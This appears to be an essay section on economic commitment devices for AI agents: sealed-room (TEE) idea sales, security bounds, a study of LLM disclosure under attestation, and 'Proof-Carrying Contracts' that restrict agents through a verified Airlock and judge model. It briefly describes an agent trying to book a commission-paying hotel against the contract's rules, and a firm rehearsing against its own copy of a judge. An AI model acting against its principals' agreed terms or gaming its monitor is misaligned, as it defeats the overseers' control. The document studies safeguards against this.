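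A shopkeeper who remembers who bought on the first day charges 0.30 that day, then 0.60 to a customer who bought and 0.30 to one who didn't. Customers foresee this, so anyone with a value below 0.60 refuses on the first day, even at 0.30. Average revenue per customer over the two days is 0.4 × (0.30 + 0.60) + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.45. A shopkeeper who forgets the customer charges 0.50 on both days and earns an average of 0.50. A has the same problem when its prompt raises the price for returning buyers, because a buyer who expects the increase has a reason to hold back in March. A might earn more by proving that its agent keeps no memory of earlier sales.

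Forgetting can also make a refusal believable. In another example, a buyer offers $4,000 for a carpet and the seller asks $10,000. Each may be bluffing, and normally both hold out for a while to look stubborn. If the buyer visibly erases all memory of how long the haggling has lasted, the seller has nothing to gain by waiting and accepts the $4,000. Schlegel and Sun construct this outcome by assuming that only the buyer can forget and that the erasure works perfectly.

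#### A sale inside a sealed room

Stephenson and colleagues apply similar hardware to the sale of an inventor's idea. A buyer won't pay without seeing the idea, and has no reason to pay after seeing it. In their model, the idea is worth ω if the two sides trade, and the inventor can earn a share α₀ of that without the buyer. Without the hardware, the buyer can take whatever the inventor discloses, so the inventor discloses nothing and ends up with α₀ω, while the buyer gets nothing.

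Now each side sends an AI agent into a TEE. The inventor's agent reveals the idea there, and the agents bargain. If they agree, the TEE releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor, and otherwise it deletes everything. The gain from trade is (1 − α₀)ω, and the agents split it equally, which gives the price

P = (1 + α₀)ω / 2

If the idea is worth $1 million with the buyer's help and $400,000 without it, the price is $700,000, and each side gains $300,000. Stephenson and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium is full disclosure and a sale at this price, if the agents serve their owners faithfully and the TEE is secure enough for the value at stake.

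They work out how secure that is. Several TEE operators share the secret, so a thief needs k of them to collude. If each breach has a chance p of detection and a caught operator pays a penalty C, the arrangement is safe for ideas worth up to

Φ = kC × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ

With k = 3, the limit is 21 times the penalty when p = 0.5 but only 1.1 times when p = 0.1. Someone who quietly opens their own server is very unlikely to be detected, so the limit falls to nearly zero. If an idea is worth more than the limit, the inventor reveals only part of it.

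The agents may also make mistakes, so the buyer gives its agent a maximum budget. In an example where the inventor's share is 60%, the buyer still gains on average until payment errors reach 0.6, compared with 0.4 without a budget. Stephenson and colleagues assume the errors are random. An agent that the other side can talk into overpaying would err in one direction, but the budget would still cap the loss.

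A budget can work as a threat. If the buyer in the example commits to paying at most $500,000, the inventor should prefer that to earning $400,000 alone. But the buyer loses every idea that would earn its inventor more than $500,000 alone. Inventors could also respond by revealing less or by insisting on seeing the budget first.

The language models available in early 2026 did not behave like the agents in the theorem. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models play the inventor's agent in 2,000 runs, and a judge model scored how much each one disclosed from 0 to 1. No real TEE was involved, only text and a simulated attestation result:

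| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.30 |
| It is in a TEE, according to the prompt | 0.45 |
| The same, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| The same, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

A failed attestation reduced disclosure in all ten models. A passed one raised it in seven and lowered it in three, with the largest drop in GPT-4o. An inventor who used such an agent would often lose the sale that the theorem predicts. It seems safer to let ordinary software check the attestation and start the agent only if the check passes, with instructions to disclose everything.

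#### Promises that don't depend on the weights

In the sealed room, the program around the agents carries out the payment and the deletion, so neither side needs to know the other agent's weights to trust that both will happen. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends this to agents that act in the outside world. Both parties use attestation to check a program called the Airlock before they sign. The agent can act only through the Airlock's tools, and each action must come with a Lean proof that the agreed clauses will still hold however the outside world responds.

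In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family with a budget of €2,000 and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but lacks the required rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking doesn't go through. The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee and releases it once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the visa has been granted. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold for any agent, even a malicious one, if the Airlock works and the descriptions of its tools are accurate. They consider only one agent under one contract, so a negotiation between two such agents would need more work.

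A could use an Airlock to stop its agent from signing any sale below 90. B could then believe this price floor without checking the agent's weights, provided that A's staff also had to sell through the Airlock.

A formula can express a price floor, but not whether an answer about defects is misleading. For such questions, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint a judge, which can be a specific model and prompt, fixed at signing. The Airlock records the judge's first verdict, so asking again doesn't change the result. A and B could have such a judge compare the agent's answers with the insurer's register of defects, and a commitment to the judge's weights would stop either firm from swapping the model.

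A could still practice against its own copy of the judge, as a developer can with an open-source guardrail. To prevent this, the auditor could choose the judge, publish only a hiding commitment to it, and reveal the weights after the sale. A would then have to accept a judge it had never tested.
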